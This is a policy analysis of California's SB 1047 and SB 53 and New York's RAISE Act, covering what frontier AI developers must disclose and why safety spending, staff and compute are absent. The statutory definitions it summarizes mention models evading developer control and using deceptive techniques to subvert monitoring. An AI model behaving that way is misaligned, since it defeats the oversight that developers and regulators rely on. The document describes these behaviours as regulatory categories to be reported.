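# What California and New York Frontier AI Laws Make Developers Disclose, and Why Safety Spending Is Not on the List

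## What the laws cover and what a spending disclosure would contain

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) regulate companies that build the most compute-intensive AI models. Both laws require these companies to publish documents on how they guard against catastrophes and to notify a state agency of certain serious incidents. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

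Both laws require developers to explain how they manage risk. Neither the enacted California text (reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53*, 2025) nor the final New York text (in the amending bill published by the New York State Senate) requires them to state how much money, how many people or how much computing power goes into safety. The closest either law comes to measuring effort is a requirement that large developers summarize, in the report accompanying a new model, the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

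### How the two laws came about

Both laws descend from SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be equally dangerous. He discussed cost and computing power as criteria for deciding which models to regulate, but did not address whether developers should report what they spend on safety.

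After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. SB 53 was written to put their recommendations into law. Staff of a California State Assembly committee wrote that the new bill was much narrower than SB 1047 and "focuses on transparency as the means of ensuring safety and accountability". New York's legislature also passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, in a form quite different from SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a chapter amendment, a New York device by which a second bill changes a law just signed. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the amendment adopted California's thresholds for computing power and revenue.

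The main dates are these:

- August 2024: the California legislature passes SB 1047, as Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, records.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes it.
- June 2025: the New York legislature passes the RAISE Act.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, which Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States.
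- 19 December 2025: Hochul signs the RAISE Act.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- 27 March 2026: Hochul signs the chapter amendment, which replaces the RAISE Act's main provisions.
- 1 January 2027: the RAISE Act takes effect.

Both states are still working on AI oversight. New York opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November 2026. Eight days later, California released recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to Varona (2026) in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

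### Which developers, and which dangers

The two laws now use most of the same terms. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or has begun to. Large frontier developers, which have heavier duties, are those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

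Whether the laws apply to a company therefore depends on two measures of its resources, training computation and revenue, but neither statute expressly requires the company to publish those numbers. The RAISE Act as first passed went further and used cost as a test. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that it applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. Legislators in both states were evidently comfortable using resource measures to select companies.

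Both laws address catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acted without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The definition also excludes risk from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere and from lawful activity of the federal government.

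A critical safety incident is an event that the developer must report to the state. The statutes list four:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

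Only the deception entry can apply before anyone has been harmed, so a developer could go for years without a reportable incident whether its safety team was large or tiny.

### Who writes each document, and who reads it

The central document is the frontier AI framework, in which a large developer explains how it assesses, mitigates and governs catastrophic risk. It must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the internal governance meant to ensure these measures are carried out. The developer must comply with its own framework and review it at least once a year.

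Developers must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. Many developers already publish similar documents, called "system cards" or "model cards", and both laws accept these if they contain the required information.

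Developers send the remaining documents to the state. In California, they go to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). In New York, they go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new unit of the Department of Financial Services. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* outlines DIGIT's role.

| Document | Who must produce it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
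| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | The public, on the developer's website |
| Transparency report, basic items | All frontier developers | The public, on the developer's website |
| Transparency report, risk assessment summaries | Large frontier developers | The public, on the developer's website |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its own models | Large frontier developers, normally every three months | Cal OES or DIGIT, in confidence |
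| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Cal OES or DIGIT; the public gets anonymized annual totals at most |
| Disclosure statement (New York only) | Large frontier developers, renewed at least every two years | DIGIT, which publishes a list of those that have filed |

The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the disclosure statement to include the developer's names and addresses, its principal owners, and three contact persons. Spending is not on this list, but the statement must also contain all the information DIGIT requires, which leaves some room for more.

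SB 53 does require cost and workforce figures, but from the state. A separate part of the act calls for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, once the legislature funds the work. The plan must include analyses of the state's cost to build and maintain the cluster and of the state's technology workforce.

### Money, staff and computing power

A disclosure of safety resources could contain up to three figures. The first is the money the developer spent on safety over a stated period, including salaries, outside evaluators and rented computing. The second is the number of safety staff, preferably in full-time equivalents, so that an engineer who works on safety one day a week counts as a fifth of a person. The third is the computing power used for safety work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or experimenting with ways to supervise them, measured in operations or hours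 of chip time. Adding the figures together would count some resources twice, since a salary is both money and staff.

Each figure can stand alone or as a share of the developer's total:

**safety share = safety resources ÷ total research and development resources**

Both quantities must cover the same period and use the same unit. Suppose a developer spends $4 billion on research and development in a year, including $120 million on safety. Its safety share by money is 120 ÷ 4,000, or 3%. If 90 of its 1,500 research staff work on safety, its share by staff is 6%. If safety work uses 2 × 10^25 of the 2 × 10^27 operations it runs for research, its share by computing power is 1%. A developer free to choose among these measures would presumably publish the 6%.

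Absolute figures and shares can also move in opposite directions. If the same developer doubles its safety spending to $240 million the next year while its research budget triples to $12 billion, the share drops from 3% to 2%. The dollar figure helps readers judge whether a team can do its job, while the share helps them judge the company's priorities.

A spending disclosure would not work without a definition of safety, which is the hard part. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do harm and also makes it a better product. A developer that counts all such training as safety could report a share many times that of a competitor doing identical work. The total used to calculate the share should exclude computing power that serves paying customers, because it is not research and including it would shrink every share. The disclosure would also need to specify the period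 the total covers. In 2023, OpenAI promised one safety effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, a fixed quantity that became a smaller part of the whole as the company grew.

### Resources, procedures and results

A law can make a company disclose the resources it puts in, the procedures it follows, or the results it obtains. Take the danger that a model might help someone make a biological weapon. A resource disclosure would state that twelve full-time specialists worked on testing for this during the year. A procedural one would state that the developer tests every new model before release and that a committee must review the findings. A disclosure of results would state that the model gave usable help on 3 of 200 test tasks. (The numbers are invented.)

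The California and New York documents cover procedures thoroughly, results in part, and resources not at all. The framework is almost entirely procedural. The risk summaries in the transparency report contain results, though only in the form the developer chooses, and incident reports disclose the worst results. California's newer laws on AI auditors, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, will not require developers to disclose resources either. The audits they regulate assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, and the two laws do not oblige any developer to commission one, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out.

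Outsiders want resource figures because a published procedure does not show whether a developer has enough people and computers to carry it out. Two developers can publish the same promise to test every model before release, while one assigns forty people for three months and the other assigns four people for a week. Test results do not fully solve this problem. A small team in a hurry may find no dangerous capability because it did not look very hard, and its summary could read much like that of a team that searched thoroughly and found none.

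Higher spending does not seem to guarantee safety, since a developer can waste money and a cheap safeguard may work better than an expensive one. This is a good reason not to rank companies by their budgets. It is a weaker reason for withholding the figures, because their main use is to help readers judge how far to rely on the procedures and test results.

Hochul expressed a similar worry when she launched a state research centre in November 2026 to test advanced AI systems independently and give the state its own results. "The stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word," she said in a release from her office, published by SUNY as *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026). The release describes the centre largely by its resources, which include more than 80 researchers and computing power from Empire AI, a $500 million public-private initiative for AI research in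 general. The RAISE Act does not itself require developers to disclose the corresponding numbers for their own safety work.

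## California's SB 1047 in its successive drafts

SB 1047 would have gone further than the laws that followed it. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care against catastrophes, hire an outside auditor every year, and keep a model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve dated versions, ending with the enrolled bill, which the legislature sent to the governor in September.

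None of four versions of SB 1047 (the introduced text, the versions of 16 April and 5 June, and the enrolled bill) required developers to report how much money, staff or computing power they devoted to safety. The drafts mention cost, but they use it to determine which models the bill covers and how large a fine can be.

### How the bill changed

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required developers to judge before training whether they could rule out, with a margin for safety, that a model would have a "hazardous capability". Hazardous capabilities included making it much easier to create a weapon of mass casualties or to do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer that could rule them out could make a "positive safety determination" and avoid most of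 the bill's other duties. Developers that could not make this determination had to write a safety and security protocol, be able to shut the model down, and certify their compliance each year.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as amended on 16 April, made this judgement optional and renamed the result a "limited duty exemption". It also let the Attorney General choose whether to sue over a violation. The first version had required a lawsuit once there was reasonable cause to believe someone was breaking the law.

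On 5 June, after the Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, the California Legislature limited it to models whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing power. It also relaxed the standard for an exemption by requiring developers to give "reasonable assurance" against a hazardous capability instead of excluding the possibility of one. The bill defined reasonable assurance as less than full or practical certainty. Wiener amended the bill after the Senate vote to address industry groups' concerns, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*.

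Later that month an Assembly committee proposed removing the exemption, so that every developer of a covered model would need a protocol and a risk assessment. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) argued that the requirements were "not onerous", since they applied only to very expensive models and broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow.

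The last amendments came on 19 and 22 August. The enrolled bill requires developers to take reasonable care, where the 3 July version required reasonable assurance. It also brings the first outside audits forward from 2028 to 2026 and requires developers to publish a redacted copy of their protocol, which under the July version would have gone only to a state agency.

| Version (2024) | Models covered | Oversight body | What the developer had to sign |
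|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Trained with more than 10^26 operations, or of similar performance | Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology | Annual certification of compliance; certification under penalty of perjury for a model judged safe |
| 16 April | Much the same | The same division | Both certifications under penalty of perjury |
| 5 June | Trained with more than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million | The same division | As in April |
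| 3 July | Also models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | The division, now under a Board of Frontier Models | Annual certification under penalty of perjury; no exemption for models judged safe |
| Enrolled bill | Fine-tuned models only if the fine-tuning cost over $10 million | The board, without the division; filings go to the Attorney General | Annual statement of compliance with no perjury clause |

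### The duties in the enrolled bill

The enrolled bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". This included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale caused by a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a human would be a serious enough crime. Other harms of comparable gravity also counted.

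Before it began to train a covered model, a developer had to:

- protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated attackers;
- build the ability to carry out a full shutdown promptly, which meant stopping both the training and every copy or derivative that the developer controlled;
- write a safety and security protocol that set out its protections, its testing procedure and the conditions under which it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether it had followed them;
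- make senior personnel responsible for ensuring that employees and contractors complied;
- publish an edited copy of the protocol and send the same copy to the Attorney General.

The protocol needed a review every year. If the developer materially changed it, a new edited copy was due within 30 days.

A second group of duties applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and record its tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and make the model's actions traceable. SB 1047 went beyond disclosure by prohibiting the developer from releasing the model, or using it beyond those three purposes, if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

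The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a statement of compliance within 30 days of a model's first release, and every year afterwards while the model remained in use. The statement had to include an assessment of the harms the model might cause and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them. It also had to describe how the officer had verified compliance, including the materials reviewed, the tests performed and any outside parties relied on. Outsiders could learn from it how carefully the officer had checked the company's compliance work, but not how many people had done that work.

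From 1 January 2026, an independent auditor would have examined the developer's compliance each year. The auditor's report had to identify any violations and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior personnel in charge had real authority. An auditor might well have commented on a badly understaffed safety team when assessing those controls, but the bill did not require auditors to count staff or examine budgets.

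The bill required developers to report a safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours. An incident was an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as a model acting without a user's request, the escape or theft of its weights, or a critical failure of the controls on it. Developers had to report an incident even if nobody had been hurt, whereas most of the incidents reportable under the later California and New York laws must have hurt someone.

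The whistleblower clause protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. They could go to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe that a developer was violating its safety duties. They could also report an unreasonable risk of critical harm when no law had been broken, including from a model too small for the bill to cover. Developers had to offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who complained. Whistleblowing was perhaps the most likely way for the state to learn that a safety team was understaffed, but only if an employee came forward and the shortage amounted to a violation or a serious risk.

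### Who would have read the filings

The enrolled bill required developers to publish only two documents, the protocol and the audit report. Developers could redact both where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or confidential information. The Attorney General could demand the unredacted versions, which the bill exempted from California's public records law. Statements of compliance and incident reports went to the Attorney General, who did not have to publish them. Developers kept the test records, but the auditor could see any unredacted material the audit required.

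Earlier drafts would have given the public different information. The proposed Frontier Model Division was to review developers' annual certifications, publish a summary of its findings, and release anonymized incident reports. It could also issue guidance and charge fees to cover its costs. In June the Assembly committee moved the division to the Government Operations Agency and put a five-member board over it. The August amendments abolished the division and left a nine-member board, mainly to approve regulations and guidance written by the agency. Its members were to include experts in AI safety, weapons and cybersecurity, an industry representative and two academics. After these changes, the public would have received redacted copies of two company documents instead of the division's summaries of other material from developers.

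The certification requirements also changed. The text introduced in February required a developer that judged its model safe to explain the basis for that judgement under penalty of perjury. The requirement for annual certifications of compliance did not mention perjury in that text or in the 8 April version. The amendments of 16 April added the penalty, and it was still there on 3 July. The enrolled bill replaced the certification with a signed statement and dropped the reference to perjury, though the Attorney General could still sue a developer for violating the act.

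### Money, staff and prices in the text

The four versions named at the start of this section never use the word "expenditure." They do use several other words that one would expect in a spending disclosure, but to refer to other things. "Budget" refers to the state's budget, which had to fund the public computing cluster CalCompute before that part of the bill could take effect. "Personnel" mainly means the senior people in charge of compliance. "Employees" are the staff whom the protocol bound and the whistleblower clause protected, and "resources" mostly means computing power that customers rent or that the state might provide.

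Section 22605 of SB 1047, as introduced, would have required any developer that sold access to a covered model to publish a "transparent, uniform" price schedule. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to do the same for their machines, and neither group could have discriminated unlawfully between customers. The clause was still in the bill on 5 June and in the committee's summary of 18 June. The enrolled bill has no section 22605 and doesn't mention a price schedule elsewhere.

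Even if the clause had survived, it would not have shown how much developers spent on safety. A price schedule lists what customers pay for a given quantity and quality of service, and a developer could charge the same price with a large safety team or none. The supporters' campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* instead presented the clause as a way to give small startups the same opportunities as larger companies, and Wiener's page on the California State Senate website described a duty to offer transparent pricing without price discrimination.

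The cost thresholds look closer to financial disclosure. From 5 June, a newly trained model was covered only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing power was worth more than $100 million. The developer had to work out the value itself:

**training cost = chip-hours used × average market price per chip-hour**

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A training run of just over 10^26 operations then needs about 69 million chip-hours. At a hypothetical market price of $2 an hour, the run costs about $139 million and the bill applies. At $1.40 an hour, training the same model costs about $97 million and the bill does not apply.

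A developer that made this calculation did not have to publish it or send it to anyone. The bill did not set up a register of covered developers, and being listed on one would at most have shown that the cost was above $100 million. The calculation used average market prices for rented computing rather than the developer's real expenses, so a company that owned its data centres or had negotiated a discount might have paid much less than the calculated figure. Most importantly, the figure measured the cost of training the whole model, with no separate amount for safety.

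Fines also depended on cost. The introduced text capped them at 10% of the cost of developing the model, "excluding labor cost", for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The 5 June version changed the basis to the market value of the computing power used in training, and the enrolled bill kept that formula for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For the $139 million model, the maximum would have been about $13.9 million for a first violation and $41.7 million for later ones. A court would have needed an estimate of training cost only when setting a fine, and that estimate would not have included safety salaries.

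SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to record the identity, business purpose and means of payment of any customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and to assess whether the customer intended to train one. The Attorney General could have requested these records. Developers with their own clusters would have been keeping records about themselves. The requirements were meant to identify who was training large models, and did not include reporting how much of a customer's computing went to safety tests.

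The earlier drafts gave the state one possible way to request resource figures. The February, April and June drafts required the annual certification to include any other "information useful to accomplishing the purposes" of the certification requirement, as determined by the Frontier Model Division. The division could arguably have asked how many people carried out the tests that a developer was certifying, though it is unclear whether it would have. A request for the company's entire safety budget would have been harder to connect to that purpose. The enrolled bill removed both the division and this item, though the agency could still have set requirements for audits.

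The enrolled bill listed four factors for a court to weigh in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, how both compared with those of similar developers, and the rigour of its risk management. Spending and staffing were not on the list. Figures for them might have served as evidence of rigorous risk management, but developers had no duty to compile them in advance.

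### The veto and the sponsors' reply

Newsom rejected the bill partly because he thought its focus on the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted regulation to be based on empirical evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and to adapt as the technology changed.

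None of these objections concerns disclosure, such as the risk of exposing trade secrets or the burden of paperwork. His message describes SB 1047 as a bill about safeguards, policies and a new state board, and does not mention the published protocols, audit reports or compliance statements. The word "transparency" appears once, as one of the principles behind other AI bills and his administration's own work. One could read his demand for evidence as a reason to collect more information from developers, though he did not draw that conclusion. Because the bill did not require developers to report safety spending, we cannot tell from the message whether he would have accepted such a requirement.

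Newsom vetoed the bill but still supported AI regulation. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, called for safety protocols and enforceable penalties, and accepted that the state might need to act without Congress. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that, on the day of the veto, he announced that his administration had enlisted a group of experts. Their work later led to SB 53.

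Newsom opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The three advocacy groups that sponsored the bill, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, replied at once with a press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). They used the same count to argue that the veto was a setback for responsible AI development around the world.

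Wiener objected to the veto in a post reproduced in *California ai safety bill 1047 vetoed gavin newsom*. He wrote that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", and that Congress was too paralysed to impose any.

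## California's SB 53, from expert report to statute

SB 53 is a disclosure law based largely on the advice of the expert working group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. The experts named five subjects on which AI developers should tell the public more, and Wiener, who wrote both bills, put three of them into SB 53. Safety spending, safety staff and computing power for safety were not among the five. Neither the July 2025 draft of the bill nor the signed law requires developers to disclose them.

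### What the experts wanted developers to disclose

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the working group. It released a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 sets of comments and published the final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any particular bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers publish what they know about their models and independent outsiders check it.

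To show how little developers were publishing, they relied on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers. The five subjects were these, with the average score where they gave one:

- data acquisition, meaning how a developer obtains its training data (32%);
- safety practices, meaning the risks a model poses (47%), the measures taken against them (31%), and the reasoning by which the developer concludes that the model is safe enough;
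- security practices, especially the protection of unreleased model weights from theft by insiders or outsiders;
- testing before release, by the developer and by others;
- downstream impact, meaning how people use the models across the economy (15%).

Bommasani and colleagues came closest to proposing a measure of effort in their advice on testing. They wanted the public to know how rigorous outside tests had been, including how long the testers had access to a model, how deep that access was, and whether the developer paid them. They did not ask for similar details about the developer's own testers, such as how many there were and how many weeks they worked.

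Staff, money and computing power appear elsewhere in the document, but Bommasani and colleagues never recommended that developers disclose how much of any of these they assign to safety. They discussed head count and training cost as possible tests for deciding which developers a law should cover. They advised against head count because companies as important as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by that measure, and they considered monetary cost hard to compare between developers. They also warned that a state agency would need enough staff to review incident reports.

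Their general principles do not rule out such figures. They argued that disclosure costs a company little when it already has the information for its own purposes, as it does with payrolls and computing bills. They also said that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure requirement if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial". A company's total head count would easily meet that standard, but the number of safety staff might not, because someone has to decide who counts as safety staff.

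### The July drafts

The transparency duties seem to have been a late addition to SB 53. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed the bill for a 16 July hearing, the Senate had already passed it 37 to 0, and its official subject was still "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers". Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed it unless amended.

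The 8 July version of the bill required developers to publish a safety and security protocol that described nine subjects "in specific detail", including their testing procedures, their mitigations and the degree to which outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments. Developers also had to publish a transparency report for each new model. If an outside firm had tested the model under contract, the developer had to disclose the time and extent of the firm's access before release, whether the firm was independent, and any limits on what it could tell the public or the government. These disclosures closely followed the working group's advice and would have given readers at least one figure for effort, though only for the outside firm's work.

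The committee then proposed a set of amendments, and Wiener agreed to them. It defended most of them by quoting the working group:

- The protocol had to state the thresholds at which the developer would consider a model dangerous. The first time a model crossed one, the developer had to tell the Attorney General.
- From 2030, an independent auditor would check every year whether the developer was following its protocol. The committee noted that both SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, as New York's legislature had just passed it, included audits. It set the date four years ahead so that a market for AI auditors could develop.
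- The bill would apply only to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue. The committee wanted to spare startups, and took the figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published nine days earlier.
- Developers had to report an incident that threatened life to the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The committee had compared the bill's 15-day deadline with the 72 hours in the RAISE Act and thought it too slow for emergencies.
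- The protocol had to state whether the developer could shut its models down. Unlike SB 1047, the bill did not require it to have that ability.
- Penalties would depend on whether the developer knew about the violation and whether it endangered anyone. For the least serious violations, the developer would have 30 days to put things right.

The audit amendment is the most relevant to safety resources. It would have required developers to give auditors all the information they needed to judge compliance and whether the protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions about the company's safety practices. An auditor could have objected to a protocol that promised "appropriate" staffing without giving details. The public would have learned less, because only a high-level summary would have gone to the Attorney General, for use in an anonymized annual report.

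The committee also deleted a legislative finding that the bill's computing threshold captured only developers "spending hundreds of millions of dollars" on their models. The finding was about the cost of building models and would not have required anyone to report their spending.

### What changed by September

Legislators removed the audits some time after the committee hearing. CalMatters reproduces the official digests of the bill's successive versions. One digest omits the 2030 audit requirement but still includes the protocol, the "specific detail" wording and the Attorney General's role.

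The Assembly made larger changes on 5 September, according to the date in a floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025). The protocol became the frontier AI framework. Developers no longer had to describe their practices in specific detail, only how they "approach" each subject. Incident reports would go to Cal OES instead of the Attorney General. In late August, Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) still listed a clause under which developers would publish their assessments of risks from internal use. Under the amended bill, developers would instead send Cal OES confidential summaries of those assessments.

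The committee's analysis gives the source of the July amendments, but the later texts and digests do not record who asked to remove the audits or soften the wording. Both changes would presumably have pleased the trade groups that opposed the bill, which is some reason to suspect their influence but not evidence that they requested the changes.

The signed text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), differs from the July bill on these points, among others:

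| Matter | July 2025, with the committee's amendments | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Main document | Protocol that describes each subject "in specific detail" | Framework that describes how the developer "approaches" each subject |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Outside testers | Time and extent of access, independence, constraints | Extent of their involvement |
| Decision to release a model | Reasoning and process, for each model | General approach, in the framework |
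| Risks from internal use | Published assessments | Confidential summaries for Cal OES |
| Incident reports | To the Attorney General | To Cal OES |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or injury |
| First crossing of a danger threshold | Reportable | Not reportable in itself |
| Revenue test | Over $100 million; no transparency duties below that | Over $500 million for the heavier duties; basic duties below that |
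| Protected whistleblowers | All employees, and suppliers of safety-related services | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |

Some of the changes made the law stricter. Developers must now comply with their own frameworks, as well as write and implement them, and must review them every year. Companies below the revenue line, which the July version would have exempted, must publish basic facts about their models and report incidents. Legislators also added "internal governance practices" to the list of subjects, which had not included it in July even after the committee's amendments. They added this clause, the closest to staffing, at about the same time as they removed the demand for specific detail.

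When Newsom signed the bill, he described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

### The framework and its governance clause

A large frontier developer's framework must describe how it approaches ten subjects:

1. incorporating national, international and industry standards;
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them;
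3. applying mitigations in light of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. securing unreleased model weights;
8. detecting critical safety incidents and dealing with them;
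9. "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes";
10. judging and controlling the risks of using its models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The ninth subject is the most likely place for a figure on staff or spending. The act's definitions do not include "internal governance practices". "These processes" presumably means the other items, so the clause covers any arrangements that ensure people carry out the testing, mitigation and security work. One could argue that a developer must therefore discuss its resources, because no arrangement can ensure this unless the company has enough people and computers.

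This reading is possible, but the wording gives it little support. The developer has to describe how it approaches instituting practices, and the word "practices" most naturally refers to committees, approval rules and lines of responsibility. Even a developer that accepted the broader reading could discuss its resources without giving a number. It might write something like this (the passage is invented):

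> The chief safety officer is responsible for this framework and reports to the chief executive. A risk committee meets every month, reviews the results of each assessment and must approve every release. An internal audit team checks compliance once a year and reports its findings to the board. Management reviews annually whether the safety teams have enough staff and computing resources.

That passage identifies who is in charge, sets a timetable and mentions staffing, but it would fit a company with six safety employees as well as one with six hundred. The Attorney General might think it lacks detail, but would have trouble showing that it fails to describe an approach to governance.

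The duty to comply with their own frameworks gives developers a reason to keep numbers out of them. Suppose a framework commits the company to at least 40 full-time evaluators, and resignations reduce the team to 35. The company is now breaking its own framework and risks a penalty. It could lower the commitment to 35, but this would probably be a material modification, so the company would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that had promised "adequate" staffing would have neither problem, and most lawyers would presumably recommend that wording. A developer that wanted to be open about its numbers could publish them elsewhere as facts, without promising to maintain them.

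In its findings, the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" and says that safety will depend partly on developers taking care in proportion to the risks. But the operative provisions standardize only the list of subjects and leave nearly everything else to the developer, including its thresholds and the amount of detail it gives. They also contain no measure of how much care a developer takes.

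### Reports to the public and to Cal OES

Developers must publish a transparency report only when they make a model available to third parties, not when only their own staff use it. At a minimum, the report must include facts about the product and a way to contact the company.

Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and any other steps taken to fulfil the framework. The summary of third-party involvement is all that remains of the July requirement to disclose the time and extent of testers' access. "Two outside organizations tested the model before release" would arguably satisfy the current requirement, whether the testers had access for two months or two days. Developers could report how many people worked on the assessments, or how much computing power the assessments used, under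 other steps. The act encourages them to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures but does not require those figures.

Developers send Cal OES summaries of risks from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule and communicate it in writing. Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. A developer that described its safety resources in these summaries would therefore inform only a few officials.

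All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If they discover that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The Cal OES report need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use of a model was involved. A developer does not have to say how many people were monitoring the model at the time or how many it assigned to the response. That information could help to distinguish bad luck from neglect.

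Members of the public can report incidents too. The working group had recommended this combination of mandatory reports from developers and voluntary reports from users. Cal OES must review the developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional. From 2027, it must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed.

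### False statements, redactions and penalties

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are implementing and complying with their frameworks. Neither rule applies to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

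These rules probably cover a developer's voluntary claims about resources. If a large developer announced that 10% of its research computing went to preventing catastrophes, and the true share was 2%, the Attorney General could argue that it had misled the public about its risk management. The company might answer that it had counted all the training that makes its models better behaved. Since the law does not define safety work, a court might accept this as reasonable. A developer that publishes no figure avoids the dispute, unless the omission makes something else it has said misleading.

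Developers may redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information removed and the reason, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no clause that lets the Attorney General demand the unredacted copies. A company might well call its safety budget a trade secret, so a figure in its unredacted framework might not appear in the published version.

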